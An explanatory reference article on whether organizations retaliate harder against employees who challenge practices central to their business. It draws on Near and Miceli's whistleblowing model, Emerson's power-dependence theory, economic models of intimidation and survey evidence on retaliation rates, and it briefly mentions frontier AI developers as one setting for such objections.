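# Do companies retaliate hardest when employees challenge what the business depends on? The argument, the evidence and frontier AI developers

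## What does it mean for a company to depend on a practice its employees challenge?

In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the American management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli argue that an organization is more likely to punish an employee for objecting to a practice when the organization depends heavily on that practice. This argument is one part of their model of whistleblowing.

Suppose a company earns 95% of its revenue from an electric kettle and 5% from a toaster. One engineer reports that the toaster's wiring can overheat and start a fire, and another reports the same fault in the kettle. The danger to any one household is the same. The company can stop selling the toaster and lose little revenue, but without the kettle it cannot pay its staff for long. If Near and Miceli are right, managers are more likely to keep selling the kettle than the toaster, and more likely to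 punish the engineer who reported the kettle's fault.

The challenged practice is the product, activity or schedule that an employee says is wrong or unsafe, which here is selling the kettle or selling the toaster. The cost of stopping is what the company loses if it stops or delays that practice. The second engineer has made a core objection, which is an objection to something the company's revenue or strategy depends on. The first has made a peripheral objection, which is an objection to something the company could give up without losing much. At frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, an employee may make a core objection to the main model or its release date, or a peripheral objection to a side product that few people use.

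### Whistleblowing and retaliation

Near and Miceli define whistleblowing as current or former members of an organization disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. The practice can be legal, as long as the employee thinks the organization has no right to engage in it, and managers may sincerely disagree. Suggesting an improvement to something the employee merely dislikes does not count, so an engineer who objects to a launch date is not a whistleblower for calling it a bad business decision, but might be for calling it a danger to the public. The person must also lack the authority to stop the practice, which rules out a chief executive who cancels a product.

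Scholars have disagreed about whether whistleblowing includes complaints made inside the organization. Some count only disclosures to outsiders, such as a regulator or a newspaper. Near and Miceli include internal complaints because these also challenge managers' authority, but they leave open whether a report to one's own boss works differently from other reports. Miceli, Near and Dworkin's *A Word to the Wise* (2009) includes examples of both kinds, in which an employee reports lead paint on a toy or persuades management to correct overly optimistic accounts before publication.

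Retaliation means harming an employee for raising an objection or making a report. Dismissal is the best-known form, but the European Union's directive on whistleblowers, in its chapter *Protection Measures*, also requires member states to prohibit demotion, pay cuts, transfers, the withholding of training, poor appraisals, harassment and ostracism, as well as threats and attempts to retaliate. Milder acts may well be more common than dismissal. In an older US survey by the Ethics Resource Center, summarized by the law firm Littler, 64% of respondents said that managers had excluded them from decisions and work, 64% reported verbal abuse, 46% a cut in hours or pay, and 32% a demotion. These are employees' own accounts, and a manager might describe the same change of duties as routine.

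The word "because" in the definition is difficult to apply. An employer who dismisses someone after an objection will often give another reason, such as poor work or a breach of confidentiality, and that reason may be true. A dismissal therefore counts as retaliation only if a court, an agency or the employer has established that the objection caused it, and otherwise as alleged retaliation.

Near and Miceli list several ways an employer can respond besides punishment. Managers may correct the wrong and reward the employee, or try to buy the employee's compliance. They may also cut the employee off from colleagues, or attack the employee's credibility so that the complaint attracts less attention. The last two harm the employee, so they count as retaliation even if nobody loses a job.

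### Emerson's account of power

Near and Miceli took the idea of dependence from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), Richard Emerson objected to calling a person "powerful" without saying over whom. Someone may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so Emerson treated power as a property of the relation between two parties, which he called actors. An actor can be a person or a group.

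Actor A depends on actor B when B can help or hinder something A wants. Two things fix how much. A's dependence rises with A's investment in the goals that B controls, and it falls as those goals become available to A from other sources. Emerson then equates power with the other side's dependence:

$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. The same holds in reverse, so that $P_{ba} = D_{ab}$.

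An employer has power over an employee because the employee needs the salary. If another firm in the same town offers the employee the same pay, the employee depends less on the employer, and the employer loses power even though nothing about it has changed. Emerson compares this to opportunity cost in economics, the value of the next-best option.

The employer depends on the employee too. In the lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, Ozan Jaquette recalls being expendable in a first job as a research analyst until learning statistical programming, a skill the employer needed and could not easily find elsewhere. Each side can have strong power over the other without the two powers cancelling out, and Emerson defines one side's power advantage as the difference between them.

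Emerson treats power as a potential that shows only when one actor demands something the other resists. An employer's power over staff may therefore stay invisible for years, until somebody objects. Emerson writes that dependence is proportional to investment and inversely proportional to availability, but he leaves exactly how the two combine to experiment, so nobody can calculate a company's dependence from his theory. It supports little more than comparisons, such as that a company depends more on one practice than on another.

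### From persons to whole organizations

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied Emerson's account to firms, as Wry, Cobb and Aldrich explain in *More than a Metaphor* (2013). The result, resource dependence theory, holds that organizations act to secure the resources they need and to limit the power of those who control them. In this theory, a firm's environment consists mainly of other organizations with their own interests, which supply it with money, materials, information or legitimacy. In *Resource Dependence Theory* (2009), Davis and Cobb illustrate mutual dependence with General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not readily get car bodies in volume anywhere else, and no other customer bought nearly as much from Fisher.

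In Jaquette's summary, an organization depends more on a supplier when the resource is more important, the supplier has more discretion over it, and there are fewer alternatives. Importance has two parts, the share of the organization's inputs or outputs that the exchange accounts for and the criticality of the resource. Nienhüser (2008), in a review also titled *Resource Dependence Theory*, quotes the book's definition of criticality as "the ability of the organization to continue functioning" without the resource, or without a market for its output.

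A firm can depend critically on something that makes up only a small part of its costs, as it may with electricity, because it stops within minutes when the supply fails. A supplier's hold over the firm also depends on whether the supplier can choose to withhold what it sells. A power company cannot simply refuse to sell to a customer, so it has less hold over the firm than the firm's need would suggest.

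The second half of the definition, about markets for output, connects the theory to the kettle, because a company's main product is how it gets money from customers. A practice's criticality is how necessary it is to the organization's survival or main goals. This definition includes goals because a practice may bring in little money today and still be the purpose of the whole strategy.

Pfeffer and Salancik rejected the idea that an organization has goals of its own. They saw it as a shifting set of coalitions, in which the groups that bring in scarce and valued resources have the most say. The people who answer a complaint may therefore depend on a practice more than the company does. If the toaster is the only product of one small division, its managers could lose their jobs over an objection that matters little to the rest of the company. Pfeffer and Salancik also held that managers interpret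 their surroundings selectively, based on past experience, and can misjudge them. Managers will respond to an objection according to how much they think depends on the practice, which an outsider may not be able to tell from the company's accounts.

Resource dependence theory has held up well in tests, but these lend only indirect support to a claim about whistleblowers because they concern how firms deal with one another or choose their leaders. Wry and colleagues examined every study in 29 leading journals that cited the 1978 book between 1978 and 2011. Most of the citations were ceremonial, and Pfeffer himself had complained in 2003 that the theory had become little more than a "metaphorical statement about organizations". Where researchers tested hypotheses from it, on mergers, joint ventures, shared directors and the succession of executives, the results largely supported them.

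Even there, Davis and Cobb point out, the early tests compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for single firms. The book reported, for example, that competitors share directors more often in concentrated industries, although American law has forbidden this since 1914. The apparent sharing probably came from industry categories so broad that they grouped paint makers with drug companies.

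### Three kinds of dependence

Researchers on whistleblowing use "dependence" for three different relations.

**The employee's dependence on the employer.** Emerson's example is a worker who depends on a salary. Near and Miceli expect people to speak up more readily when they have other job prospects, when family or friends can support them, or when they are partly loyal to a profession, and less readily when unemployment in their field is high. This dependence mainly affects who objects in the first place.

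An employer depends on an employee who is critical to operations or hard to replace, because that person can leave and take valuable knowledge along. Near and Miceli infer that the employer has less freedom to retaliate against such a person, and that large organizations will retaliate more than small ones because they can more easily reassign one person's work. Losing the employee is one way retaliation can harm the organization, along with legal liability and bad publicity. When Near and Miceli wrote, the only earlier study of how this dependence affects retaliation had used crude measures and found mixed results.

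**The employer's dependence on the challenged practice** is how much the organization would lose by stopping the practice, given its best alternative. This is the relation in the kettle example. Near and Miceli break it down into how critical the practice is and whether the organization has other ways to operate. Their example is a multinational that has to bribe local officials in order to run sales offices in a country. If the company can find a legal substitute for the bribes, it can stop paying them and stay, but otherwise it will resist change.

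The third relation has had less attention than the other two. Sumanth, Mayer and Kay (2011) reviewed explanations of retaliation in *Why good guys finish last*, and the main ones were differences in power and resource dependence between the whistleblower and the retaliator. Those are facts about two parties, and they could be the same for both engineers at the kettle company. The engineers might have equal seniority and savings and equally scarce skills, and still be treated differently because of what they objected to.

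The relations can also have opposite effects on punishment. Suppose the engineer who objects to the kettle is the only person who understands its heating element. The company depends heavily on the product, which makes punishment more likely according to Near and Miceli's argument. But it also depends heavily on the engineer, which makes punishment more damaging to the company. If the engineer keeps the job, that does not refute the argument, because the company's dependence on the engineer may have outweighed its dependence on the kettle.

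The third relation also stretches Emerson's theory, which equates one actor's dependence with another's power. A kettle cannot make demands or withhold itself, so it has no power to match the company's dependence on it. Emerson's two variables, the value of the thing and the lack of substitutes, still apply. The actors in this case are the customers who pay for the kettle, the lenders who expect repayment from its sales, and the regulator or journalist who might act on what the engineer says.

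A company's dependence on a practice varies with its best alternative, so the practice's share of revenue is only a rough guide. Say the kettle brings in $5 million a month and accounts for 95% of revenue. If the company can start selling a repaired version after one month, stopping costs about $5 million plus the repair. If no repair exists, the company loses all the income it would have earned from the kettle. Employees who object often ask only for a delay, and the cost of a delay depends on factors such as whether customers wait or go to a competitor.

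### Dependence is different from seriousness

How much an organization needs a practice is a separate question from how much harm the practice does. The need can be high or low, and so can the harm. All four combinations occur, as these invented cases illustrate.

| | The company could easily stop | The company could hardly stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Grave harm** | A paint maker uses a toxic pigment, and a safe one costs the same | A drug company's only medicine damages some patients' hearts |
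| **Slight harm** | A shop prints misleading "was/now" prices on a few items | A subscription business lives on customers who forget to cancel a $3 monthly fee |

If dependence drives retaliation, the employee who objects to the $3 fee is in more danger than the one who objects to the toxic pigment, and if gravity drives it, the reverse is true. Only the top-left and bottom-right cases can therefore help distinguish the two explanations, because both make the same prediction in the other two.

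Near and Miceli's model distinguishes the seriousness of a wrong from the organization's dependence on it. They treat seriousness mainly as a reason people report, since a grave wrong seems more worth acting on, others are more likely to take up the complaint, and the observer may feel ready to endure retaliation for it. They treat dependence mainly as a reason organizations resist.

The harm a practice does and the cost of stopping it often rise together, because both grow with the size of the business. The kettle company sells far more kettles than toasters, so the same fault puts far more households at risk if it is in the kettles. Near and Miceli also expect few complaints about minor matters to reach outsiders, because the public would not support them. If so, the cases that become known will mostly be serious, and few will fall in the bottom-right corner of the table, where they would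 help most in telling the two explanations apart.

The harm a practice causes can also make a company depend on it less. Near and Miceli describe a company that learns from an internal complaint that one of its products may injure people. If the facts come out, injured customers may sue, and the expected cost of the lawsuits can exceed what the product earns. A practice that was critical the week before then costs more than the alternatives, and the company may choose to halt production. The size of this effect depends on who is harmed. The kettle company has to consider lawsuits from the owners of burnt kitchens, but where victims are scattered or cannot trace their injury to the product, a practice can be gravely harmful and stay as profitable as before.

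## Why might dependence make a company punish the employee who objects?

A company can refuse to withdraw a product it depends on without punishing the employee who complained about it. Near and Miceli's argument covers both decisions. Dependence gives managers an obvious reason to keep the product, but it is less clear why it would also lead them to punish the employee, since punishment has drawbacks and does not answer the objection.

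### From noticing a wrong to punishing the person who reports it

Near and Miceli model whistleblowing as four decisions in a fixed order. The employee who notices the practice makes two, and the organization's managers make the other two.

1. The observer decides whether the practice is illegal, immoral or illegitimate. Clear evidence makes a "yes" more likely, and so does a conflict with the observer's own values or the organization's stated ones.
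2. The observer decides whether to report it. This is more likely when the wrong seems serious, the observer knows where to take the complaint, and nothing short of a report seems likely to work.
3. Managers decide whether to stop the practice. They are more likely to do so if the organization has another way to operate, or if they think that doing nothing will prove expensive.
4. Managers decide whether to punish the employee. They are more likely to do so if the organization depends little on that person, if it has no alternative to the practice, or if they think the charge is frivolous.

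The condition about frivolous charges allows for Near and Miceli's point that managers may act legitimately when they ignore or silence a complaint they believe is invalid. The sequence can also start again if an employee whose internal complaint fails takes it to a newspaper, or if one who suffers retaliation reports that as a new wrong.

Two of their propositions concern punishment. According to Proposition 8a, reprisal is more likely when the organization does not depend heavily on the whistleblower. (The printed sentence explains this by the whistleblower being powerful or the organization small, which are conditions under which the organization does depend on the person, but the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.) According to Proposition 9, organizations that depend heavily on their wrongful behavior are more likely both to refuse to stop it and to retaliate.

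The argument for the second half of Proposition 9 is that a complaint threatens an organization more when the organization depends on the practice being challenged, and that organizations punish or silence people more readily when the threat is greater. The second claim comes from Weinstein's *Bureaucratic Opposition* (1979).

Near and Miceli's example of a multinational that bribes local officials shows what the threat might be. Suppose an accountant reports the bribes. If the company can offer jobs to the officials' children instead, a substitute they suggest, the accountant has done it little harm. Without a substitute, the company could lose all its sales in the country if the accountant goes to a prosecutor.

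### How punishment can protect a practice

Punishing someone helps to keep a practice going only if it changes what happens next. There are several ways it could do that.

Punishment may silence the employee. Someone who no longer attends the relevant meetings cannot collect more evidence, and someone who fears losing a job may decide not to go to a regulator. Near and Miceli describe isolation as a way to stop information from reaching the whistleblower and from spreading to others. Silencing works best early, when few people know about the problem. Dismissal is a risky way to silence someone, since a former employee has less to lose by talking.

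Once the complaint is public, managers may try to discredit the employee with regulators, journalists and customers. These people usually cannot check a technical claim themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust. A dismissal for misconduct makes the employee look less reliable, whether or not the misconduct happened.

Punishment can also deter colleagues who have noticed the same fault from speaking up, so it may be worthwhile for the company even after the employee has told everything. For this to work, colleagues have to connect the punishment with the objection, and the employer usually has legal reasons to deny any connection.

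Finally, managers may want to remove someone whose job allows them to block a decision, such as an engineer who signs safety certificates and can hold up a launch but not cancel the product. A more compliant replacement protects the practice even if no outsider ever hears of the dispute. Near and Miceli also count people whose job is to report wrongdoing, such as internal auditors, as whistleblowers. They cite a US Defense Department auditor who alleged an involuntary transfer after reporting a contractor's prices for aircraft parts. Such a transfer can take an auditor away from the accounts in question, whatever the reason for it.

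None of these effects is worth much to a company that would lose little by stopping.

### When punishing pays

Near and Miceli do not give a formula, so the following one is this reference's own illustration. Suppose managers have already decided not to stop voluntarily, and now choose between leaving the employee alone and retaliating. Let

- $S$ be the cost of stopping the practice,
- $p_1$ be the chance that the company has to stop anyway if it leaves the employee alone,
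- $p_0$ be the chance that it has to stop if it retaliates, and
- $R$ be the cost of punishing, which includes lost staff, legal liability and bad publicity.

Without retaliation the company expects to lose $p_1 S$. With retaliation it expects to lose $p_0 S + R$. Punishing is therefore cheaper when

$$(p_1 - p_0) \times S > R$$

The left side is the expected saving from punishing the employee. Suppose an employee objects to a side product that would cost the company $10 million to stop. Retaliation would cost $5 million and cut the chance of having to stop by 20 percentage points. The expected saving is 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million, so retaliation would cost more than it is expected to save.

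Now suppose the employee objects to the main product, which would cost $1 billion to stop. Many people already know about the problem, so retaliation would cut the chance of having to stop by only 2 percentage points. The expected saving is 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million, which exceeds the $5 million cost of retaliating. Retaliation would be worth its cost if it cut the chance by more than half a percentage point, compared with more than 50 points for the side product.

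This argument assumes that punishment makes the company less likely to have to stop the practice. If punishment instead draws attention to the problem, $p_0$ is higher than $p_1$ and the left side is negative. Suppose a dismissal leads to a lawsuit and press coverage, and the chance of having to stop rises from 10% to 13%. This adds $0.3 million to the expected loss for the side product and $30 million for the main product, in addition to the $5 million in each case. A company that depends heavily on the practice then has more reason to leave the employee alone.

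Police who beat peaceful demonstrators sometimes win the protesters new supporters and alienate people on their own side, an effect the political theorist Gene Sharp called political jiu-jitsu. *The dynamics of employee dissent* applies the idea to organizations that attack whistleblowers. Managers who fear this kind of backlash might still punish an employee who objects, but in a way outsiders are unlikely to notice, such as taking the employee off a project. So heavy dependence could lead to quieter retaliation rather than more of it.

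Proposition 8a affects $R$, since losing a valuable employee is part of the cost of punishing. If the person who objects to the main product is the only one who can run a $25 million project, $R$ rises from $5 million to $30 million. That exceeds the $20 million saving, so the company does better to keep the person. But a respected expert is also more likely to persuade a regulator, which raises $p_1$. If punishment could silence or discredit that expert, it would also save the company more, so an employee's importance can make punishment either more or less worthwhile.

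Laws against retaliation also work by raising $R$. In the example, a law that doubled the cost of punishing to $10 million would make no difference to a company protecting its main product. *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process* (Near, Dworkin and Miceli, 1993) reviewed three sets of studies and concluded that legal procedures seemed ineffective at getting organizations to respond well to whistleblowers, while procedures that organizations designed themselves did better. Legal procedures may be ineffective partly because they raise $R$ too little, though the formula does not explain why internal procedures would help.

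In Near and Miceli's example, a company halts an unsafe product because it fears lawsuits. The example concerns the earlier decision of whether to stop at all. In the formula, $S$ has fallen to zero or below, so the company has nothing left to protect. However, this assumes that the danger will become public. If managers think they can keep the employee quiet, they will expect fewer lawsuits, and the product remains worth selling. The same internal report can therefore lead to a recall at one company and retaliation at another, depending on how confident managers are that they can keep it quiet.

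The formula treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the manager who decides may depend on the product more than the company does, while the company pays the legal bills. Retaliation can therefore make sense to the manager even when it is bad for the company. Managers also have to guess the probabilities, and probably nobody can estimate differences of one or two percentage points. The formula is therefore most useful for seeing whether each factor makes retaliation more or less attractive.

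### Concession costs and disruption costs

Political scientists have a similar account of how organizations respond to protest. In *Local Struggles*, part of a book on the US civil rights movement, Luders (2012) explains the results of local campaigns by how their targets, such as businesses and city governments, weighed two costs. Turner and De Fazio describe these costs in *Vacillators or Resisters?*. Concession costs are what a target loses, or expects to lose, by agreeing to the demands. Disruption costs are what the movement inflicts on it until then, for instance through a boycott. Combinations of the two costs give four typical responses.

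| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out against the demands |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: gives in | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

The concession cost is similar to the cost of stopping. The disruption cost differs from the cost of punishing because a boycott hurts a company for as long as it refuses to concede, even if it punishes nobody. The formula above leaves this out because it covers only what happens after managers have decided to refuse.

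A single employee who complains internally causes little disruption. If the complaint is about the main product, the company is likely to be a resister, as Near and Miceli would expect. If the employee goes to the press and customers start to leave, the cost of conceding and the cost of disruption are both high, and the company may dismiss the employee one month and announce a safety review the next. An outsider who sees only one of these acts could easily misjudge how dependent the company is.

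Luders's account is less reassuring than Near and Miceli's for someone who objects quietly to a side product. Both costs are low, so the company follows custom, which could mean punishment in a company or industry where managers usually punish dissent.

Turner and De Fazio tested the theory on the Northern Ireland government's response to the civil rights marchers who demanded fair housing and equal votes in local elections in 1968. William Craig, the minister of home affairs, faced high costs whether he conceded or resisted, so the theory predicted that he would vacillate. He resisted throughout, lost his cabinet post over it, and kept opposing the movement for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the theory should include emotion and ideology, because Luders had relied on rational cost assessment alone. A founder's attachment to a product might likewise lead a company to resist when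 costs alone would predict vacillation.

Freeman (1985), in *The Effect of the Union Wage Differential on Management Opposition*, argued that the more a union raises wages, the more it cuts profits and the stronger management's reason to oppose it. Data from union elections run by the US National Labor Relations Board supported this, with larger wage premiums leading to more opposition and fewer union successes. This is what we would expect if employers resist harder when conceding costs more. But opposing a union includes lawful campaigning, so the result is stronger evidence about when employers refuse to concede than about when they punish.

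### Economic models of retaliation

Economists have modeled retaliation as a threat made in advance. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2014) describes a game with three players, who could be a regulator, a manager who may break the rules, and an employee who would see it. The manager can see whether the regulator intervenes but not whether the employee has reported anything, and so threatens to retaliate against the employee if the regulator intervenes.

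Let $\sigma_1$ be the chance that the regulator intervenes after a report and $\sigma_0$ the chance that it intervenes without one. Let $L$ be the manager's loss from an intervention and $K$ the cost of carrying out the retaliation. If the employee reports, the manager expects to lose $\sigma_1 L$. If the threat keeps the employee quiet, an intervention is less likely, but the manager has to carry out the threat when one happens, so the expected loss is $\sigma_0 (L + K)$. After rearranging, the threat pays when

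$$(\sigma_1 - \sigma_0) \times L \geq \sigma_0 \times K$$

As in the earlier formula, a bigger loss makes intimidation more worthwhile, but here the manager pays for retaliation only if an intervention comes despite the employee's silence. In the side product example, the loss is $10 million and retaliation costs $5 million. If a report raises the chance of intervention from 10% to 30%, silence saves $2 million, and the threat costs an expected 0.1 × $5 million = $0.5 million. The threat is worth making, although punishing the employee afterwards was not. Dependence may therefore matter less for threats than for dismissals, provided that employees believe the threats and do not report them too.

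In the model, a manager also has a reason to punish an employee after the practice has ended. Retaliation can no longer save the practice, but letting this employee go unpunished would make it harder to frighten the next one.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue that a regulator that intervenes after every report, and only then, reveals to the manager exactly who reported. The regulator should sometimes intervene without a report, so that employees can plausibly deny having made one. With the payoffs in their numerical example, the best policy is to intervene in half of the reported cases and about 5% of the rest. The published version of their paper, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), reaches the same general conclusion about regulators that respond too closely to reports.

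Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2008), in *Public Disclosure, Private Revelation or Silence*, separate the cost of fixing a problem from its gravity. In their model a manager sets penalties for reporting before the employee decides whether to speak. Both the cost of fixing a violation and the damage if it becomes known grow with its gravity $v$, which runs from 0 to 1, and graver violations are more likely to come out by themselves. A manager who cares only about the firm prefers not to hear about any violation less grave than

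$$\frac{\alpha}{q(\alpha + \delta)}$$

and penalizes employees who report one. Here $\alpha$ is the cost of fixing per unit of gravity, $\delta$ is the extra damage to the firm's reputation, and $q$ determines how likely the violation is to come out if the employee says nothing. With $q = 0.4$, $\delta = 4$ and $\alpha = 1$, the cutoff is 0.5. If fixing costs twice as much, it rises to 0.83, so the manager punishes reports about many more violations. That agrees with Proposition 9. Above the cutoff, though, the manager wants to know, fixes the problem and punishes nobody, because a violation that grave will probably come out anyway. Dependence and gravity work in opposite directions, at least where grave harms are hard to hide. The model also assumes that penalties cost the manager nothing, which leaves out most of what $R$ stands for.

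An employer may dismiss someone who reported misbehavior for another reason, such as low productivity. In the model in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), the employer wants to dismiss unproductive employees in any case, and productive ones only if they report. Unproductive employees then have a reason to file meritless reports if reporting protects them from dismissal. In the paper's laboratory experiment, protecting everyone who reported increased reporting of misbehavior but also led to meritless claims. Prosecutors responded less to reports as a result, and misbehavior did not fall as predicted. A dismissal is therefore better evidence of retaliation when the employee had been doing good work.

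### Objections that nobody makes

Near and Miceli point out that employees who believe their organization depends on a practice will not expect it to change, and so may say nothing. They cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% named the prospect of achieving something as one of the two most important influences on whether to report, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. An employee who objects to a core practice has reason to doubt that reporting will achieve anything and to fear retaliation.

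This makes the argument hard to test by collecting known cases. In a hypothetical company, 100 employees notice a fault in the main product and 100 notice one in a side product. Ten report the main product's fault, and managers punish six of them. Fifty report the side product's fault, and managers punish ten. Reporting the main product's fault carries a 60% risk of punishment, compared with 20% for the side product's, as Near and Miceli would predict. But a researcher who counted only the punished employees would find more who had objected to the side product.

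Comparing rates avoids that mistake, but the people who report are still not typical. Those who object to a main product despite the risk may have rare skills and other job offers, so punishing them would hurt the company, and the observed rate would be too low. They may instead be the people most willing to go to the press, which provokes harsher responses and would make the observed rate too high.

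Companies can also prevent objections without punishing anyone. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, show how rewards for whistleblowers can lead employers to choose staff for being unlikely to report as well as for being productive. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model by the economists Zheng and Nan in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker who could either fix it or report it outside. If the reward for reporting is too large, the manager may keep the defect quiet. A company with a great deal to lose from a report has the strongest reasons to screen its staff or hide defects in these ways, and it may have few retaliation cases because few employees are in a position to object.

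A lack of complaints can therefore mean that nothing is wrong or that employees are afraid, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel note. In a laboratory, researchers can see misbehavior that nobody reports, which Mechtenberg and colleagues give as a reason for running their experiment. However, their main treatments varied the rules for protecting whistleblowers, not how much the employer would lose by stopping the misbehavior.

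## What do surveys of whistleblowers show?

To test Near and Miceli's argument directly, researchers would have to know what an employee objected to, what the organization would have lost by stopping it, and how managers then treated the employee. Many surveys cover the objection and the treatment, but few cover what the organization would have lost, so most of the evidence is indirect.

There is also little research on what happens after employees report wrongdoing. In *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025) searched business and management journals and found 34 empirical studies from 1982 to 2024. Twenty-six had American participants. In 31 of the 34, researchers looked only at the whistleblower's side, so the rates in these studies are strictly rates of alleged retaliation.

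### The rate depends on whom researchers ask

Miceli and Near (1994) surveyed members of a professional institute for internal auditors, employees who check an organization's accounts and controls. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, a short press summary, covers the 490 auditors who had reported misconduct where they worked.

Rothschild and Miethe (1999) found their whistleblowers through a support service. Rothschild told Joshi (2005), in *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, that the American magazine *Parade* had printed the service's phone number, and that the man who ran the service shared the numbers of nearly 1,000 callers. These callers formed the basis of a sample of 394 whistleblowers and 218 "silent observers", who had seen wrongdoing and not reported it.

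Other researchers have surveyed whole workforces. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that protects federal employees, surveys them about wrongdoing and reprisals. *Blowing The Whistle* compares the Board's results from 1992 and 2010. The rates from all these sources differ greatly.

| People who had reported wrongdoing | Source | What they said happened |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* | About 8% suffered retaliation |
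| US federal employees who thought others knew they had reported, 1992 and 2010 | *Blowing The Whistle* | About a third perceived threats or reprisals in both years |
| Identified whistleblowers at a US military base, 1997 | Edirisinghe and colleagues | 37% suffered some form of retaliation |
| 92 whistleblowers in several countries, 2018 | Edirisinghe and colleagues | Employers dismissed 63% |
| Callers to the support service who had reported internally | Joshi | 69% lost their jobs or had to resign or retire |
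| Callers to the support service who had reported externally | Joshi | 84% lost their jobs or had to resign or retire |

Employees whose boss thanks them and fixes the problem have little reason to call a support line. The 69% and 84% figures therefore come from people who were already in trouble, and would badly overstate the risk to an ordinary employee who reports something.

Most of the wrongdoing the auditors reported was waste, embezzlement, or employees taking bribes and kickbacks, which cost the employer money. A company usually gains by stopping embezzlement, so Near and Miceli's argument predicts little retaliation in such cases. The auditors' low rate of retaliation fits that prediction, but it would also fit a simpler account, in which employers tolerate criticism from people they pay to criticize.

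### Surveys that measured dependence on the practice

The auditors were more likely to face retaliation when stopping the wrongdoing would have harmed the organization's performance. This is close to the definition of dependence on the challenged practice, so the survey is one of the few direct tests of the argument. Retaliation was also more likely when the wrongdoing harmed the general public, when the complaint remained unresolved, and when management identified an auditor who had reported anonymously.

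Eight percent of 490 is only about 39 people, so Miceli and Near used a case-control method, which medical researchers use to study rare diseases. The method compares people who have a disease (the cases) with similar people who do not (the controls) to find how the two groups differ. Here the cases were auditors who suffered retaliation, and the controls were auditors who reported misconduct without suffering it.

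The comparison uses odds. In an invented example, 500 auditors report misconduct and managers punish 40 of them. Of those 40, 24 believe that stopping the practice would hurt the organization and 16 do not. Of the other 460, 115 believe it and 345 do not. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{24/16}{115/345} = 4.5$$

If the researchers randomly select only 40 of the 460 as controls, about 10 will believe that stopping would hurt and 30 will not, so the odds among them are still one to three and the ratio is still about 4.5. Researchers can therefore estimate the strength of the association from a small sample, but they need the full survey to find the risk of punishment. In the sample of 80, managers punished 24 of the 34 who believed that stopping would hurt, or 71%, but among all 500 they punished 24 of 139, or 17%.

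Miceli and Near then used conditional logistic regression, which compares each case with its own matched controls and can handle several predictors together. The result was in the direction Proposition 9 predicts. But with about 39 cases, very few auditors can have dealt with wrongdoing that was expensive to stop but did the public little harm, and such cases would best separate the effect of dependence from that of gravity.

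Rothschild and Miethe's survey found that retaliation was most certain and most severe when the misconduct was systemic and part of how the organization regularly made its profits. This comes closer still to the idea of a core objection, since selling the faulty kettle is part of how the company earns its living, while an embezzler's theft is not, even if it is large.

The way they recruited people distorts this finding less than it distorts their overall rates. Selecting people because they were punished does not create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose managers punish 600 of 1,000 employees who object to a core practice and 200 of 1,000 who object to a peripheral one. One in ten of the punished employees calls the support line, as does one in a hundred of the others. The callers will include 64 core objectors, 60 of them punished, and 28 peripheral objectors, 20 of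 them punished. The punishment rates among callers are therefore 94% and 71%, compared with true rates of 60% and 20%. Both are far too high and the gap between them is smaller, but the odds ratio is 6 both among callers and among all objectors.

Other kinds of selection could create one. Employees who lose a job over a company-wide practice may be especially likely to seek help, because they face a larger opponent or a longer lawsuit. The callers also judged for themselves what was systemic, and someone who lost a job after reporting one bad batch has some reason to conclude that the whole company is corrupt.

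A third survey measured organizations' dependence on wrongdoing, but not how that dependence affected retaliation. In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) analyzed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organizations. Employees who saw wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they had convincing evidence, if it was serious and if it affected them directly. Whistleblowers were more likely to report it to someone outside the organization if the organization seemed to depend on the wrongdoing and threatened retaliation.

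This complicates the other two surveys. If dependence leads people to report outside the company, and employers punish outside reports more, then core objectors will suffer more retaliation even if managers never consider how much they need the practice. Dependence would still cause the extra retaliation, but through the employee's choice of whom to tell. Rothschild's figures of 69% and 84% fit this account, but they also fit the reverse, in which an employee complains internally, gets punished and only then calls a regulator. To tell these apart, researchers would have to know whether the retaliation or the outside report came first for each person.

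### Does being valuable protect an employee?

*Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation* (Parmerlee, Near and Jensen, 1982) reports a survey of people who had filed complaints of employment discrimination, including nurses, bridge painters and university professors. Organizations were more likely to retaliate against employees they valued for their age, experience or education. This is roughly the opposite of Near and Miceli's later expectation that an organization would be less likely to punish people it depends on. Organizations also retaliated more when the case lacked public support.

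One explanation, suggested by Edirisinghe and colleagues, is that older whistleblowers have better access to information about wrongdoing and so expose more serious cases. If so, the danger they pose outweighs their value to the organization. Age and education may also be poor measures of how much an organization depends on an employee. A company can replace a well-educated manager more easily than the one technician who understands an old machine.

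In *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, Rehg and colleagues (2008) later surveyed military and civilian employees of a large US base and received 3,288 responses. Using structural equation modeling, a technique for estimating several connected relationships at once, they found that men with little power in the organization suffered more retaliation, as Near and Miceli would predict, but that power made no such difference for women. In a summary by INFORMS, the journal's publisher, Miceli notes that even women with significant power were not protected. Both men and women suffered more retaliation when they lacked support from others.

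Edirisinghe and colleagues note that researchers have usually measured power by a person's status, or by how much the organization depends on that person. Resource dependence theory is one of the three theories that guide most of this research, but researchers have mainly used it to ask how valuable the employee is to the organization, and seldom how valuable the practice the employee challenges is.

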